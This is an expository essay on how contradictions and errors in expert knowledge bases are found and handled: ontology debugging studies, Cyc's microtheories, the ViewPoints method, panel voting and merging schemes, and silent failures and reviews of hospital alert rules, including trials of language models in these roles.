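In the first study, 29 students looked for five faults in an ontology by writing their own test cases, which were statements that the corrected ontology must or must not imply. They found 77% of the faults on average, but only ten students found all five. For 14 students, the debugger kept the correct diagnosis among the first three on its list. Only five of them chose it, as did five of the 15 students for whom it was further down.

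The students were also overconfident. Their average confidence was about 83%, but only 34% found the correct diagnosis, and those who got it wrong were slightly more confident than those who got it right. Confidence is therefore a poor basis for deciding whose correction to accept.

In the second study, 23 better-trained students debugged one ontology by answering the program's questions and the other by writing test cases. Each ontology started with more than 1,000 possible diagnoses.

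| | Answering questions | Writing test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 91.3% | 89.1% |
| Students who found every fault | 17 of 23 | 16 of 23 |
| Average time | 24.9 minutes | 34.0 minutes |
| Average mouse clicks | 64 | 139 |
| Average confidence | 93% | 92% |

The questions saved a statistically significant amount of time and effort, but they did not significantly improve the results. About a quarter of the students made at least one mistake, and mistakes were equally common with both methods.

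One wrong answer can lead a debugger to identify the wrong statement as faulty. Suppose a doctor who thinks of aspirin as a blood thinner mistakenly answers that it is an anticoagulant. The debugger then rules out statements 1 and 2 as the source of the error. When the doctor correctly answers that aspirin doesn't need INR monitoring, the debugger identifies statement 3 as faulty. Deleting that statement removes the contradiction, but it may also remove the conclusion that patients on warfarin need INR monitoring. The reasoner reports no error because the ontology is now consistent.

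Clearer questions should reduce such mistakes. In the first study, 24% of the test cases about what must *not* follow were wrong, compared with 10% of those about what must follow. Rodler and colleagues also gave the students written exercises, which showed that negation and nested expressions made statements harder to understand. They built a scoring system that rates "every X is a Y" as easiest and gives a low score to statements such as "no undergraduate has a degree" when written in the ontology's formal notation. The scores correlated only modestly with the share of correct answers (0.36), so a debugger can use them to avoid confusing questions but not to decide which answers to trust.

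The students had an advantage over doctors because their written description contained every correct answer, and no such document exists for medicine. The studies therefore show how often trained people misread formal statements or a clear description, but reveal little about how often specialists would be wrong about the subject or disagree with one another. The ontologies were also small, with around 50 to 60 classes.

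Disagreement may have more to do with words than with facts. Shchekotykhin and colleagues note that users of a shared ontology often have different local understandings of its terms. Two doctors could agree on everything aspirin does and still disagree about whether to call it an anticoagulant. The debugger accepts one answer and uses it to rule out diagnoses, so someone has to settle the meaning of the word first. (Some systems keep such contradictions on purpose.)

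### Language models as sources of answers

Language models can also answer a program's questions about meaning, much as a domain expert would. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2025) describes a version of LogMap, a program that matches concepts in one ontology with those in another. LogMap handles most matches itself and asks a language model only about uncertain ones, such as whether two medical terms refer to the same thing. This version ranked among the top two systems overall in the biomedical part of a 2025 competition.

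Models have been less reliable at working out what an ontology implies. *When Corrective Hints Hurt* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded by newer models, on 180 questions about ontologies. A reasoner determined each correct answer by checking whether the claim or its opposite contradicted the ontology. If one did, the other must follow, and if neither did, the answer was "unknown". GPT-5.4 was right 43.9% of the time on its own and 97.8% when it also received the reasoner's verdict. With a prompt that added a corrective hint, it was right only 67.2% of the time. The 97.8% is unsurprising, since the verdict reveals the answer. A debugger already has a reasoner for such questions, but needs help judging whether a statement is true of the world, which a reasoner can't do.

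Asking a model to write the repair is riskier. The *LLM+Graph@VLDB'2025 Workshop Summary* (2026) reports a talk by the computer scientist Angela Bonifati on correcting inconsistencies in property graphs, which are databases of linked facts. The models she and her colleagues tested often proposed repairs in a valid format, but very few were correct. She concluded that people still had to be involved. Those tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. But a repair that is in a valid format and removes the contradiction can still be wrong, as deleting statement 3 would have been for patients on warfarin.

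If maintainers use a model to answer a debugger's questions, they need to record which answers came from the model. Each answer becomes a test case that later repairs must satisfy, so a wrong answer can block the right correction, as a wrong stored diagnosis can in ripple-down rules.

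## Cyc and ViewPoints: keeping contradictory expert views

An ontology debugger treats a contradiction as a sign that somebody made an error. Often somebody did, for example by mistyping a dose, and the error needs correcting. *Using ViewPoints for Inconsistency Management* (Easterbrook and Nuseibeh, 1996) defines a mistake as an action that the person responsible would acknowledge as an error, perhaps after some persuasion.

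Other contradictions arise because two authors had different situations or meanings in mind. A dose for adults conflicts with a dose for infants until someone records which patients each is for. Two authors may disagree about whether aspirin is an anticoagulant only because they define the word differently. Deleting either statement could lose something true, so it is better to add the missing condition or give the two meanings different names.

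Experts can also understand each other and still disagree, as the specialists did over whether to add a second drug to MYCIN's penicillin. Better evidence might resolve a dispute like that, but evidence alone can't determine how much risk of side effects a patient should accept for a slightly better chance of a cure. A knowledge engineer who deletes one side's rule to make the system consistent is making a medical decision. The Cyc and ViewPoints projects let a system keep both views instead.

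### Contexts in Cyc

The computer scientist Doug Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense, such as the knowledge that people have to be awake to eat. His team wrote this knowledge by hand as statements. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) puts the total at tens of millions of statements and 2,000 person-years of work.

At first, all of Cyc's statements had to fit into one shared world. Lenat (1998), in *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, recalls that this became harder as Cyc grew. In 1989, when Cyc passed 100,000 rules, the team divided it into hundreds of contexts, or *microtheories*, each a group of statements that share a set of assumptions. According to *Microtheories v2*, each microtheory must be internally consistent, but different microtheories may contradict one another.

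Cyc contains the statement that you can usually see people's noses. In the context of total darkness, it might also contain the statement that you can't see anything. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explains that the two statements don't conflict, because the one about noses belongs to a context that assumes adequate light.

Contexts in Cyc inherit statements from more general contexts. Statements about sporting events also apply to baseball games, and statements about baseball games apply to professional baseball, unless the narrower context has a statement that overrides them. This lets people make exceptions to a whole group of general rules without editing them.

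Moving a statement between contexts takes more care when the contexts have different assumptions. Lenat writes (ist C P) for "P is true in context C". If P depends on an assumption A that the new context doesn't share, P should become "if A, then P" there. One of his examples is Heaven's Gate, a cult whose members believed that a UFO was hiding behind the comet Hale-Bopp. In the context of the cult's beliefs, "a UFO is hiding behind the comet" is true. In the context of *New York Times* editorials, the statement becomes "if the cult's beliefs are right, a UFO is hiding behind the comet", which the editorial writers can accept without believing in the UFO.

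A hospital could treat its specialists' opinions the same way. Its general context would contain "if Dr. Smith is right, add chloramphenicol". That accurately records the disagreement, but it doesn't help a doctor on the ward until someone decides whether Dr. Smith is right.

Contexts also don't help when two statements share all their assumptions and still contradict each other. *CYC*, Copeland's critical review of the project, describes one of Cyc's early remedies. The program traced the two conflicting conclusions back to their premises and, if it could, rejected one of them, using notes from the people who had entered the knowledge.

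### What Cyc's builders reported

Lenat found that contexts made knowledge faster to enter. Authors didn't have to repeat shared assumptions in every rule. He lists more than twenty assumptions behind "if it's raining outside, carry an umbrella", including that the person has a free hand and that the wind isn't as strong as a hurricane. Authors could also often copy and edit a similar statement from the same context.

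One of Cyc's tools warns the person entering a statement when it seems to contradict an existing one. Lenat and Marcus consider this "usually a good thing" because it prompts that person to work out the context in which each statement holds, such as the years when it was true. By 2023, Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

However, Lenat reported in 1998 that the time spent choosing the right context had offset these gains. Authors who chose carelessly caused wrong answers, and those who ignored contexts left the system with a few enormous ones. Cyc sometimes failed to combine a fact in one context with a rule that needed it in another. Moving statements between contexts took so much computing that the team allowed it only in trivial cases. Lenat proposed describing each context by twelve properties, including time, place, culture and who holds the belief, so that authors could fill in values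 instead of searching a long list of contexts.

A misplaced rule is hard for a domain expert to find because the rule itself may be correct. Unless it conflicts with the rules around it, as some did in ONCOCIN, the expert needs a trace that shows each rule's context.

People still disagree about which context a statement belongs in. Doug Foxvog used to design ontologies at Cycorp, the company behind Cyc. In the online discussion *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc* (Sowa, 2026), he complained that after he left, Cycorp had moved many statements into the most general context, which all the others inherit from. In his view, "Bilbo Baggins is a hobbit" doesn't belong there, since it isn't true in every possible world.

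These accounts come mostly from people who built Cyc. None of them measures how many errors the contexts prevented or caused.

### Anne and Bob describe a telephone

The ViewPoints approach came from Anthony Finkelstein, Steve Easterbrook, Bashar Nuseibeh and their colleagues, who studied how teams write requirements, the documents that set out what a new system should do. Many software tools rejected any change that would make such a document inconsistent, so an analyst couldn't record an idea that contradicted it until the team had settled the disagreement.

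A ViewPoint is one party's part of the document. It has an owner, a subject, a notation, a plan of work and a *work record*, which lists every change and every check. Owners can write things that contradict other ViewPoints. Rules state how the parts should fit together, and owners choose when to check the parts against them.

Easterbrook and Nuseibeh illustrate this with two analysts who are specifying a telephone. Anne describes making a call and Bob describes receiving one. Each draws a diagram of the telephone's states, such as "idle", "ringing" and "connected", with arrows for the events that lead from one state to another. One check says that if Anne's diagram has an arrow between two states, and Bob's diagram includes both states, his must have the arrow too:

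arrow in A from X to Y, and X and Y both in B → arrow in B from X to Y.

The check fails. In Anne's diagram, putting down the receiver while connected makes the telephone idle. Bob's diagram has both states but no such arrow, because he assumes that a call continues when the person who *received* it hangs up, as it did in many telephone systems. They could treat "connected as caller" and "connected as callee" as separate states, but they can't agree, so they postpone the decision. The failed check stays in the work record.

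They then run a different check, which prompts Bob to include a broader state, "off hook", that Anne has already drawn. He adds it, along with her arrow from "off hook" to "idle". Since "connected" is part of "off hook", his diagram now shows that hanging up ends the call. The first inconsistency has disappeared, but only because Bob's diagram now contradicts what he believes, and he doesn't notice. The software logs the side effect in his work record but doesn't alert him, because there may be many such effects.

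Later, when Bob adds call forwarding, he discovers the problem and removes the arrow. The software warns him that this may undo an earlier repair. He runs the first check again, finds that the inconsistency is back, and renames his state to distinguish it from Anne's.

Anne's diagram still shows a call ending when the other person hangs up. A further check, which treats the two diagrams as telephones in the same call, finds that this conflicts with Bob's diagram. Normally the software would suggest adding the missing arrow to Bob's diagram. But the work record shows that he had deleted a matching arrow, so the better suggestion is to delete Anne's, which she does.

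One conflict still remains. If the caller hangs up while Bob's user is forwarding the call, the connection ends in Anne's diagram, but Bob's diagram doesn't include this event. None of the checks covers this situation, so passing every check doesn't guarantee even that the parts agree.

Postponing was only one of the analysts' options. Easterbrook and Nuseibeh list five:

- ignore the inconsistency if it does little harm;
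- delay a decision until more information is available;
- circumvent the problem by changing or switching off the check for a special case;
- ameliorate it with a partial repair;
- resolve it.

Even an inconsistency that the owners ignore should stay on record in case it becomes more serious.

Delay can be worthwhile because a contradiction often means that someone has left out a reason. In another of their examples, an operating system had to complete every command within two seconds, and designers spent days trying to speed up one that used the disk heavily. The analyst eventually explained that users only needed quick feedback, so a message saying how long the command would take was enough. Weakening the time limit would also have removed the contradiction, but it would have left users waiting without feedback.

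The telephone example is invented, and the prototype software supported only some of these steps. *Restructuring Requirements Specifications for Managing Inconsistency and Change*, by Russo, Nuseibeh and Kramer, tests viewpoints more realistically, on a fairly large specification from a NASA project.

### When a majority contradicts itself

Anne and Bob could wait to resolve their disagreement because nobody was using their telephone yet, but a hospital has to decide tonight whether to give a patient amoxicillin. Sabetzadeh and Easterbrook point out in *Analysis of Inconsistency in Graph-Based Viewpoints* that the classical approach can merge viewpoints only after their owners have made them consistent.

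A vote looks like a fair way to do that. Suppose that a woman has pneumonia and once had a rash after taking penicillin. Three doctors vote on a fact, a rule and a conclusion:

| | *p*: She is allergic to penicillin | If *p*, then *q*: If she is allergic, withhold amoxicillin | *q*: Withhold amoxicillin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dr. Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Dr. Clark | No | Yes | No |
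| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each doctor's views are consistent. Dr. Baker thinks the allergy is too mild to matter in a serious infection, and Dr. Clark thinks a virus caused the rash. But a majority vote on each statement would conclude that she is allergic, that an allergic patient should not get amoxicillin, and that she should get it. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Because of it, a panel can't safely build a knowledge base by voting on one statement at a time, even if every member reasons perfectly.

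The hospital could avoid the contradiction by having the doctors vote only on the fact and the rule, and letting the inference engine derive the conclusion. The system would then withhold amoxicillin, although two of the three doctors would give it. If the doctors voted only on the conclusion, the patient would get the drug.

### Ranking, measuring and arguing

Suppose Dr. Adams, who is outvoted on the treatment, is right. Ranking the sources would help her if the hospital ranked her first, perhaps because she specializes in allergies. The system would then accept all her statements and add only the statements from her colleagues that are consistent with hers. If she ranked last, the system would reject her view whenever it conflicted with theirs, however good her evidence.

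*Distance-based merging* looks for the consistent set of answers closest to the doctors' own, measured by how many of their answers would have to change. Adopting Dr. Adams's set would mean changing two of Dr. Baker's answers and two of Dr. Clark's, a total of four. Dr. Baker's and Dr. Clark's sets also total four, so the three sets tie. The only other consistent set (the patient isn't allergic, the rule holds, but withhold the drug anyway) totals five.

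A common version of the method counts only the basic facts, here whether she is allergic and whether to withhold the drug, and derives the truth of the rule from them. Dr. Baker's view then has the lowest total, two, compared with three for each of the others. It wins because it lies between his colleagues' views, even though both of them accept the rule he rejects. The calculation doesn't take into account who is right, so a correct minority view wins only if it happens to be a good compromise or if someone has given its holders more weight.

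*Argumentation* compares experts' reasons instead of counting votes. Dr. Clark argues that a virus caused the rash, which conflicts with Dr. Adams's claim that it was an allergy. If Dr. Adams has a positive skin test, she defeats his argument. If she can also answer Dr. Baker, for example by showing that the next reaction could be much worse, her conclusion stands even though two doctors disagree with her. This method gives a correct minority its best chance if its members can explain their reasons. Experts often can't, as Clancey found with the physicians who could not explain their own rules.

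Cyc uses a form of argumentation, in which it compares the arguments for conflicting conclusions. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, Fred lives in the Spanish city of Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but in the example most residents of Vitoria speak Basque. Cyc finds an argument for each language and chooses Basque, because information about Vitoria is more specific than information about Spain. Other rules rank recent arguments above old ones and experts' arguments above novices'. Lenat replaced most of Cyc's certainty factors with such comparisons because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

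But preferences can conflict too. If a novice gives a short argument and an expert gives a long one, Cyc needs another rule to decide whether brevity or expertise matters more. Lenat suggested that each context could have its own preferences. When neither argument can defeat the other, the outcome again depends on a ranking that someone chose.

### Rebuilding rules from a panel's marks

Rainer Knauf, Avelino Gonzalez, Klaus Jantke and their colleagues developed a method that has experts judge solutions to test cases and then changes the rules to match. Knauf, Philippow and colleagues (2000), in *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, describe the procedure. Both the system and the experts solve each case. The organizers remove the names, mix up the solutions and ask the experts to rate all of them, including their own. Each expert also states how certain each rating is. The system's score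 for a case is a weighted average,

score = Σ *wᵢcᵢrᵢ* / Σ *wᵢcᵢ*,

where *rᵢ* is expert *i*'s rating, *cᵢ* is the expert's certainty and *wᵢ* is an estimate of the expert's competence on that case. All three range from 0 to 1. The estimate of competence takes into account whether the expert answered "I don't know", whether the expert marked down his or her own solution after seeing the others, and how colleagues rated that solution.

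A rule's score is the average over the test cases that used it. A rule is "guilty" if it gives a final answer and another solution scored better. If the same alternative is best for all the rule's test cases, the program puts it in place of the rule's conclusion. Otherwise, it divides the cases by their best solution and writes new conditions to separate them. To keep the new rules readable for experts, the program then shortens them by reusing intermediate conclusions from the old rules (Knauf, Philippow and colleagues, 2002, *System Refinement in Practice*).

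The method is designed to change as little as possible, so it keeps the system's answers in cases the panel didn't test. This assumes that a competent engineer wrote the original rules. The ratings are anonymous, which should also keep a senior doctor's reputation from overriding a junior doctor's good idea.

But it could produce a dangerous rule in the case of the three doctors. Suppose the system withholds amoxicillin because of its rule that patients with a penicillin allergy should not get it. Dr. Adams rates "withhold" 1 and "give" 0, and her colleagues do the opposite. With equal weights and certainty, "give" scores 0.67 and "withhold" 0.33. If this woman is the only test patient with a penicillin allergy, the program changes the rule to "if the patient has a penicillin allergy, *give* amoxicillin". Dr. Adams and Dr. Clark would both reject that. Dr. Clark objected to the earlier rule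 that a rash means an allergy, but the program searches for faulty rules only among those that give final answers.

More test patients would reduce this risk. If the panel agreed to withhold the drug from other allergic patients, the program would have to find conditions that set this woman apart. It might choose irrelevant conditions, because each new rule starts with every recorded value that its cases share. If all of those patients had blue eyes and the system recorded eye color, blue eyes would become a condition.

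More cases wouldn't necessarily help Dr. Adams, because her colleagues' low marks for her solution also lower the estimate of her competence. She can lose influence by being right when they are wrong. Knauf and colleagues assume that the panel is omniscient as a team, although not necessarily individually. Here one member does know the right answer, but the marks don't show which one. Knauf and colleagues acknowledge this limit ("More can't be done") and call a solution "correct" only in the sense that no other human solution got better marks.

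Despite its title, the 2002 paper reports no trial with a real panel. However, it sensibly advises developers to rebuild, rather than refine, a system that fails in many cases or in safety-critical ones. A hospital could also keep the losing solutions and the reasons for them, as a ViewPoints work record would, so that a later reviewer could see that Dr. Adams had objected.

### Who picks the context

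The weakness of keeping contradictory views is that someone still has to decide which one applies to a patient. In Cyc, that is whoever selects the contexts. Foxvog explains that users create a context for their own project and choose which existing theories it inherits. They can select one economic or political theory over another, just as they can select flat or curved space. If a hospital's software supplier selects Dr. Baker's context, Dr. Adams's rules remain in the knowledge base but have no effect on the hospital's patients. She may have been better off with a debugger, because it would have forced an argument over the conflicting rules.

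Defenders can reply that every method involves such a choice, and that contexts make it visible. A panel's average hides who disagreed, and a programmer who deletes a rule may leave no sign that anyone held another view. With named contexts, users can compare the competing views, and Cyc can record the source of the information in each one. The hospital could run the same patient's case through both doctors' contexts and see whether the treatment changes. If it doesn't, the doctors don't need to settle the dispute that night. Two laboratories with their own ripple-down rules could make the same comparison, as could two experts who reviewed the same machine-written rules and disagreed.

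The reply is good as long as the people affected can see the choice. Lenat and Marcus think everyone affected by an AI system should be able to inspect its ethical rules. A trace that lists only rules and facts doesn't meet that standard, because a patient or reviewer can't tell from it that another expert's rules would have given a different answer. The hospital would also need to record which contexts it left out, who made that decision and why.

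## Hospital alerts: rules that fail silently and clinicians who review them

Many doctors now encounter rule-based systems as alerts in the electronic health record, the software in which hospitals keep patients' notes, orders and test results. An alert rule looks much like one of MYCIN's rules. If a patient's record meets certain conditions, the software shows a message, often with a button for ordering a test or a drug. An *interruptive* alert stops the user's work until she responds, while a passive one only appears on the screen. Users can *override* most alerts by dismissing the message without following it.

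A pathologist can read a wrong comment on a blood test and reject it, but an alert rule that has stopped working produces nothing to reject. Most patients shouldn't trigger an alert anyway, so a doctor who sees none can't tell whether the rule is working.

### Four failures at one hospital

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which had built its own record system.

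| Alert | Cause | Duration | How people noticed | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still looked for 40 | November 2009 to February 2013 | By chance, in a demonstration | 9,774 missed alerts |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two stray conditions to the rule | 850 days | Researchers saw a gap in a graph, after the alert had resumed | 176,708 missed alerts |
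| Chlamydia screening and many others | A software upgrade disrupted the program that processed reminders | A few days | Many users complained at once | 859,182 false alerts |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | A drug-classification service began reporting that no drugs were antiplatelets | 19 days | Users complained almost at once | 69,592 false alerts |

The two floods of false alerts were hard to overlook. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained reminders to order mammograms, Pap smears and a cholesterol test. A programmer had renamed some variables, which was not supposed to change how reminders worked. The other flood began when someone restarted the server that ran the classification service. The alert then recommended aspirin or a similar drug for heart patients who were already taking one. Despite the early complaints, the teams needed almost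 three weeks to find the cause and fix it.

The rules were correct in both floods of alerts, so an expert who checked only the rules would have found no error. TEIRESIAS had the same limit because it left faults in the inference engine to the programmers.

### Why the amiodarone rule looked correct

Amiodarone treats irregular heart rhythms but often makes the thyroid underactive, so the hospital wanted patients on the drug to have a yearly thyroid (TSH) test. The rule suggested a test if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had a TSH test in the past year.

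A heart specialist who read this rule would have agreed with it, because the fault was in the link between the word "amiodarone" and the number that stood for the drug in patients' records. Even a reader who saw the number 40 in the rule could have spotted the fault only by knowing that someone working on another part of the system had replaced that number.

The alert also failed gradually. Patients who were already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so the alert still appeared for them. New patients got the new code, but the rule required a year of treatment, so no alerts were missed in the first year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and others started it under the new code. In February 2013 Adam Wright, who led the study, used this alert as an example while demonstrating the record system, and it didn't appear for several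 test patients who should have triggered it. The staff corrected the rule the next day so that it accepted both codes.

Most of the checks in earlier sections would have missed this fault. The rule didn't conflict with any other. Lockheed's CHECK looked for conditions that could never be met, but this one could still be met because old records contained the code 40. A regression test on a stored patient from 2008 would have passed for the same reason. The true-or-false questions of knowledge-level debugging would have worked. The doctor says that the patient takes amiodarone and the system can't confirm it, so the fault must be in how the system checks for the drug. But someone has to notice the missing alert first.

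### Two conditions that nobody could explain

After the demonstration, Wright and colleagues graphed the daily firings of all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. They found one in the lead-testing alert. Because Massachusetts requires regular testing, this alert was meant to appear for children between 23 and 29 months old who had not had a lead test in the past six months. Its firings dropped sharply in 2009, stopped, and resumed in 2011, while the alerts for children aged one, three and four continued as usual.

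Knowledge engineers at the hospital were supposed to record every change to a rule, with the reason, in a separate database. The database showed no change to this rule since 2006. The researchers found a little-known log in the record system that stored changes automatically. It contained several edits at about the right times, but a software fault had garbled the log, so they couldn't work out the order or the dates. Finally, they had old backup tapes restored and compared the version of the rule from before the failure with the one in use during it.

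The broken version had two extra conditions, for the child's gender and smoking status. Neither specified which values to accept, and the software treated an empty condition as false, so the rule could never fire. Someone later removed both conditions, again without recording it. The researchers suspect that a knowledge engineer had meant to edit a different rule. The hospital would then have tested only the rule the engineer meant to change, because it had no regression tests for the others.

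Reading this rule, unlike the amiodarone one, would probably have helped, because any pediatrician would have asked why a two-year-old's smoking status mattered. But nobody had a reason to open it, and the investigation never established why it contained those conditions. TEIRESIAS had stored an author, a date and a reason with each rule more than thirty years earlier.

### Estimating what didn't happen

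To estimate how many alerts were missing, Wright and colleagues fitted a linear model to the days on which each alert worked properly:

expected firings per day = *a* + *b* × date + *c* × weekend.

The date term allows for gradual growth in the number of alerts. "Weekend" is 1 on Saturdays and Sundays and 0 otherwise, because far fewer alerts fire on weekends. The model predicts the number of alerts for each day of the failure, and the estimate of missing alerts is the predicted total minus the actual total. For amiodarone, the model predicted 33,293 alerts and the system produced 23,519, so an estimated 9,774 were missing.

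These counts are of alerts rather than patients, and the lead alert could appear several times in one visit because the system generated it again whenever another user opened the child's chart. Some doctors will also have ordered the test without a reminder. The study therefore doesn't show how many children went untested, or whether any came to harm.

### Whether other hospitals have the same problem

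The researchers also sent a survey to a mailing list for chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw them at least once a year. Users' reports were the most common way of finding malfunctions (24 officers, compared with 9 for ongoing testing). None was totally confident that their hospital's procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence.

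The 93% figure is weak evidence of how common malfunctions are. Officers chose whether to reply, and those who had dealt with a malfunction had more reason to. The researchers call the sample nonrepresentative. But officers could report only the failures they knew about, so the two who had never seen a malfunction may have had some they didn't notice.

*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence, from Oregon Health and Science University, which used Epic's record system. The researchers looked at graphs of 226 alerts over five years and picked out 21 with suspicious changes. Four were malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations and nine remained unexplained. Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions.

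One alert that malfunctioned was a reminder to give flu vaccine before discharge. Staff switched it off after each flu season and twice forgot to switch it back on. Another prompted for patients' heights in a blood cancer clinic, where doctors need them to calculate chemotherapy doses. It stopped when the hospital retired that clinic's entry in the scheduling system. From these results, Kassakian and colleagues estimate that a hospital with more than 200 alerts will probably have one or two malfunctions a year.

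They also tested a less demanding method, the *control chart*, which factories use to spot production faults. The chart compares an alert's monthly count with its usual count and triggers a warning when the two are too far apart. For example, if an alert fires 100 times in an average month, the standard deviation is about 10, so a count more than three standard deviations away, below 70 or above 130, triggers a warning. The chart also flags long runs of counts on one side of the average and steady rises or falls.

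The charts worked for 154 of the alerts and caught 18 of the 19 suspicious changes that the expert saw in that group. They also flagged 44 alerts in which he saw nothing wrong, so only 29% of the warnings matched his judgment. A match meant only that he also thought the graph looked odd, not that the alert had malfunctioned. Staff would have had to investigate all 62 flagged alerts to find at most four confirmed malfunctions.

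*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar patterns of failure across organizations and record systems. *A scoping review of rule-based clinical decision support malfunctions* (2024) collected 130 cases from 28 articles.

### Rules that were wrong from the first day

A graph can show only changes, so it won't expose a rule that has always been wrong. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine malfunctions in which a rule mishandled how a patient takes a drug. Several hospitals, for example, had an alert that suggested a beta-blocker for certain heart patients who weren't taking one. Their lists of beta-blockers included timolol, which comes as eye drops for glaucoma. The alert therefore stayed off for heart patients who used the eye drops, because they appeared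 to be getting treatment for their hearts already.

A correct list can also become wrong when a new product appears. Varenicline tablets help people stop smoking, and in 2021 American regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. One hospital's software automatically added the spray to its list of stop-smoking drugs, so smokers with dry eyes no longer triggered the alert that recommended help with quitting. One of the researchers discovered this after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray. As a more dependable method, the researchers recommend searching for lists that mix drugs acting on the whole body with eye drops, creams and other local forms, and notifying the knowledge engineer whenever an existing drug becomes available in a new form.

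Some of the false alarms were easier to find because doctors had complained in the box for override reasons. When the system told one doctor to monitor the level of cyclosporine in a patient's blood, the doctor wrote, "Cyclosporine is eye drops!" Such comments are useful but numerous. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) report in *Why do users override alerts?* that Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville collected 85,886 in a year. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 summarize the comments on eight alerts and asked five experts to rate the results without knowing who had written them. The experts found the model's summaries more complete than those of two physicians (3.4 against 2.7 out of 5) and about as accurate. Summaries of override comments can't reveal alerts that failed to appear, because doctors can only override alerts they see.

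### Clickbusters

Vanderbilt had the opposite problem, too many alerts. In early 2020 its 419 alerts fired 488,425 times a week, and users accepted only 1.5% of them. Among the 42,982 that interrupted people's work, they accepted 9.1%. McCoy, Russo and colleagues, in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, describe a program called Clickbusters, in which doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff each chose an alert and reviewed it in ten steps:

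1. Read the alert's logic and find out when it fires.
2. Check how often it fires and how often users accept it.
3. Look up its history and the people who worked on it.
4. See it as users do, for example by reading their override comments.
5. Review the medical evidence.
6. List possible improvements, including turning it off.
7. Discuss them with the clinicians and managers concerned.
8. Make the change in a development copy of the system.
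9. Test the new version and release it.
10. Measure the result and share it.

These steps give the reviewer much of what a displayed MYCIN rule lacked, including the rule's purpose and the reasons for earlier changes. They also involve people who receive the alert, such as the family doctors who usually order breast screening, even though a cancer specialist may know most about it.

The organizers turned the alert reviews into a contest. Reviewers earned points for each stage they completed, multiplied by a score for how burdensome and complicated the alert was. The three with the most points won a "golden mouse" trophy and gift cards worth $100 to $250. In two rounds of about three months each, 24 people reviewed 84 alerts. They changed 42, turned off 10 and left 32 alone. Some reviewers spent two hours and others twenty or more. The organizers needed about 120 hours to prepare the training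 material and the data.

McCoy and colleagues report 71,227 fewer firings a week, a reduction of 15.43%. That percentage is the sum of the two rounds' separate results, 10.38% and 5.05%. Measured against the original 488,425 firings, the reduction is 14.6%. More than half of it came from turning off one unnecessary alert about chronic care, which had fired 40,813 times a week. A primary care doctor proposed the change, and specialists made it. The doctor was not among the staff Vanderbilt had trained to build alerts, which suggests that a domain expert can find a major flaw without technical training.

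The pandemic complicated the count because it changed patient numbers in 2020. To adjust for this, the researchers used the alerts that nobody had modified as a baseline. If those fired 20% less often, the researchers credited the program with only 80% of the drop in the modified alerts. This works for an alert that someone turned off, but it is too generous for one that someone edited. If an edit had no effect and the alert fell from 1,000 firings to 800, in line with the unmodified alerts, the program would still be credited with preventing 160 firings.

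Vanderbilt University Medical Center's news report describes the 71,227 alerts as "interruptive". This can't be right, because the hospital had fewer than 43,000 interruptive alerts a week to begin with.

### Whether fewer alerts mean better care

McCoy and colleagues counted how often alerts fired but did not report whether patients got better care. Removing useless alerts could improve care by reducing *alert fatigue*. Clinicians who see many useless alerts may start dismissing all of them, including important ones. Earlier studies found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. If Clickbusters removed mostly useless alerts, staff may now pay more attention to the rest, though the published results don't show whether they accepted more of them.

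The number of alerts doesn't show whether they are useful. If fewer alerts counted as success, the broken lead rule in Boston would be a success because it spared doctors about 208 alerts a day, and repairing the amiodarone rule would be a failure because it increased firings. The contest's scoring also steered reviewers away from silent rules, because an alert's score depended partly on how often it fired and how often users overrode it. A rule that never fired earned fewer points than an equally complicated one that fired constantly. A hospital that wants to catch both silent failures and useless alerts needs to review the rules that fire least as well as those that fire most.

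An override does not prove that an alert was wrong, either. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomized trial from June 2026, the alerts came from a language model rather than a set of rules. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases, and the experts thought the clinicians' decisions were justified in only 28.4%. The trial also found no evidence that the system improved the use of antibiotics. These alerts differ from the ones at Vanderbilt, but the trial suggests that low acceptance does not prove a rule is bad and that sound advice may not change treatment.

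### Changes proposed by ChatGPT

Reviews like these take a lot of staff time, so Vanderbilt's researchers tried having software propose the changes. In *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, Wright and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of ChatGPT the logic of seven alerts from the Clickbusters program. They mixed its 36 suggestions with 29 from the human reviewers and asked five experts to rate each from 1 to 5, without saying which was which.

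| | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Useful for improving the alert | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Acceptable without edits | 1.8 | 2.8 |

ChatGPT wrote nine of the 20 best-rated suggestions, but only two of its 36 suggestions averaged 3 (neutral) or higher for being acceptable as written. One included a drug called "etanerfigut", which doesn't exist. The experts also disagreed. ChatGPT suggested that certain antidepressants raise the risk of nausea after surgery. Two experts found this useful, while another said that antidepressants may reduce it. The ratings may not have been fully blind, since ChatGPT's suggestions were more than twice as long as the others.

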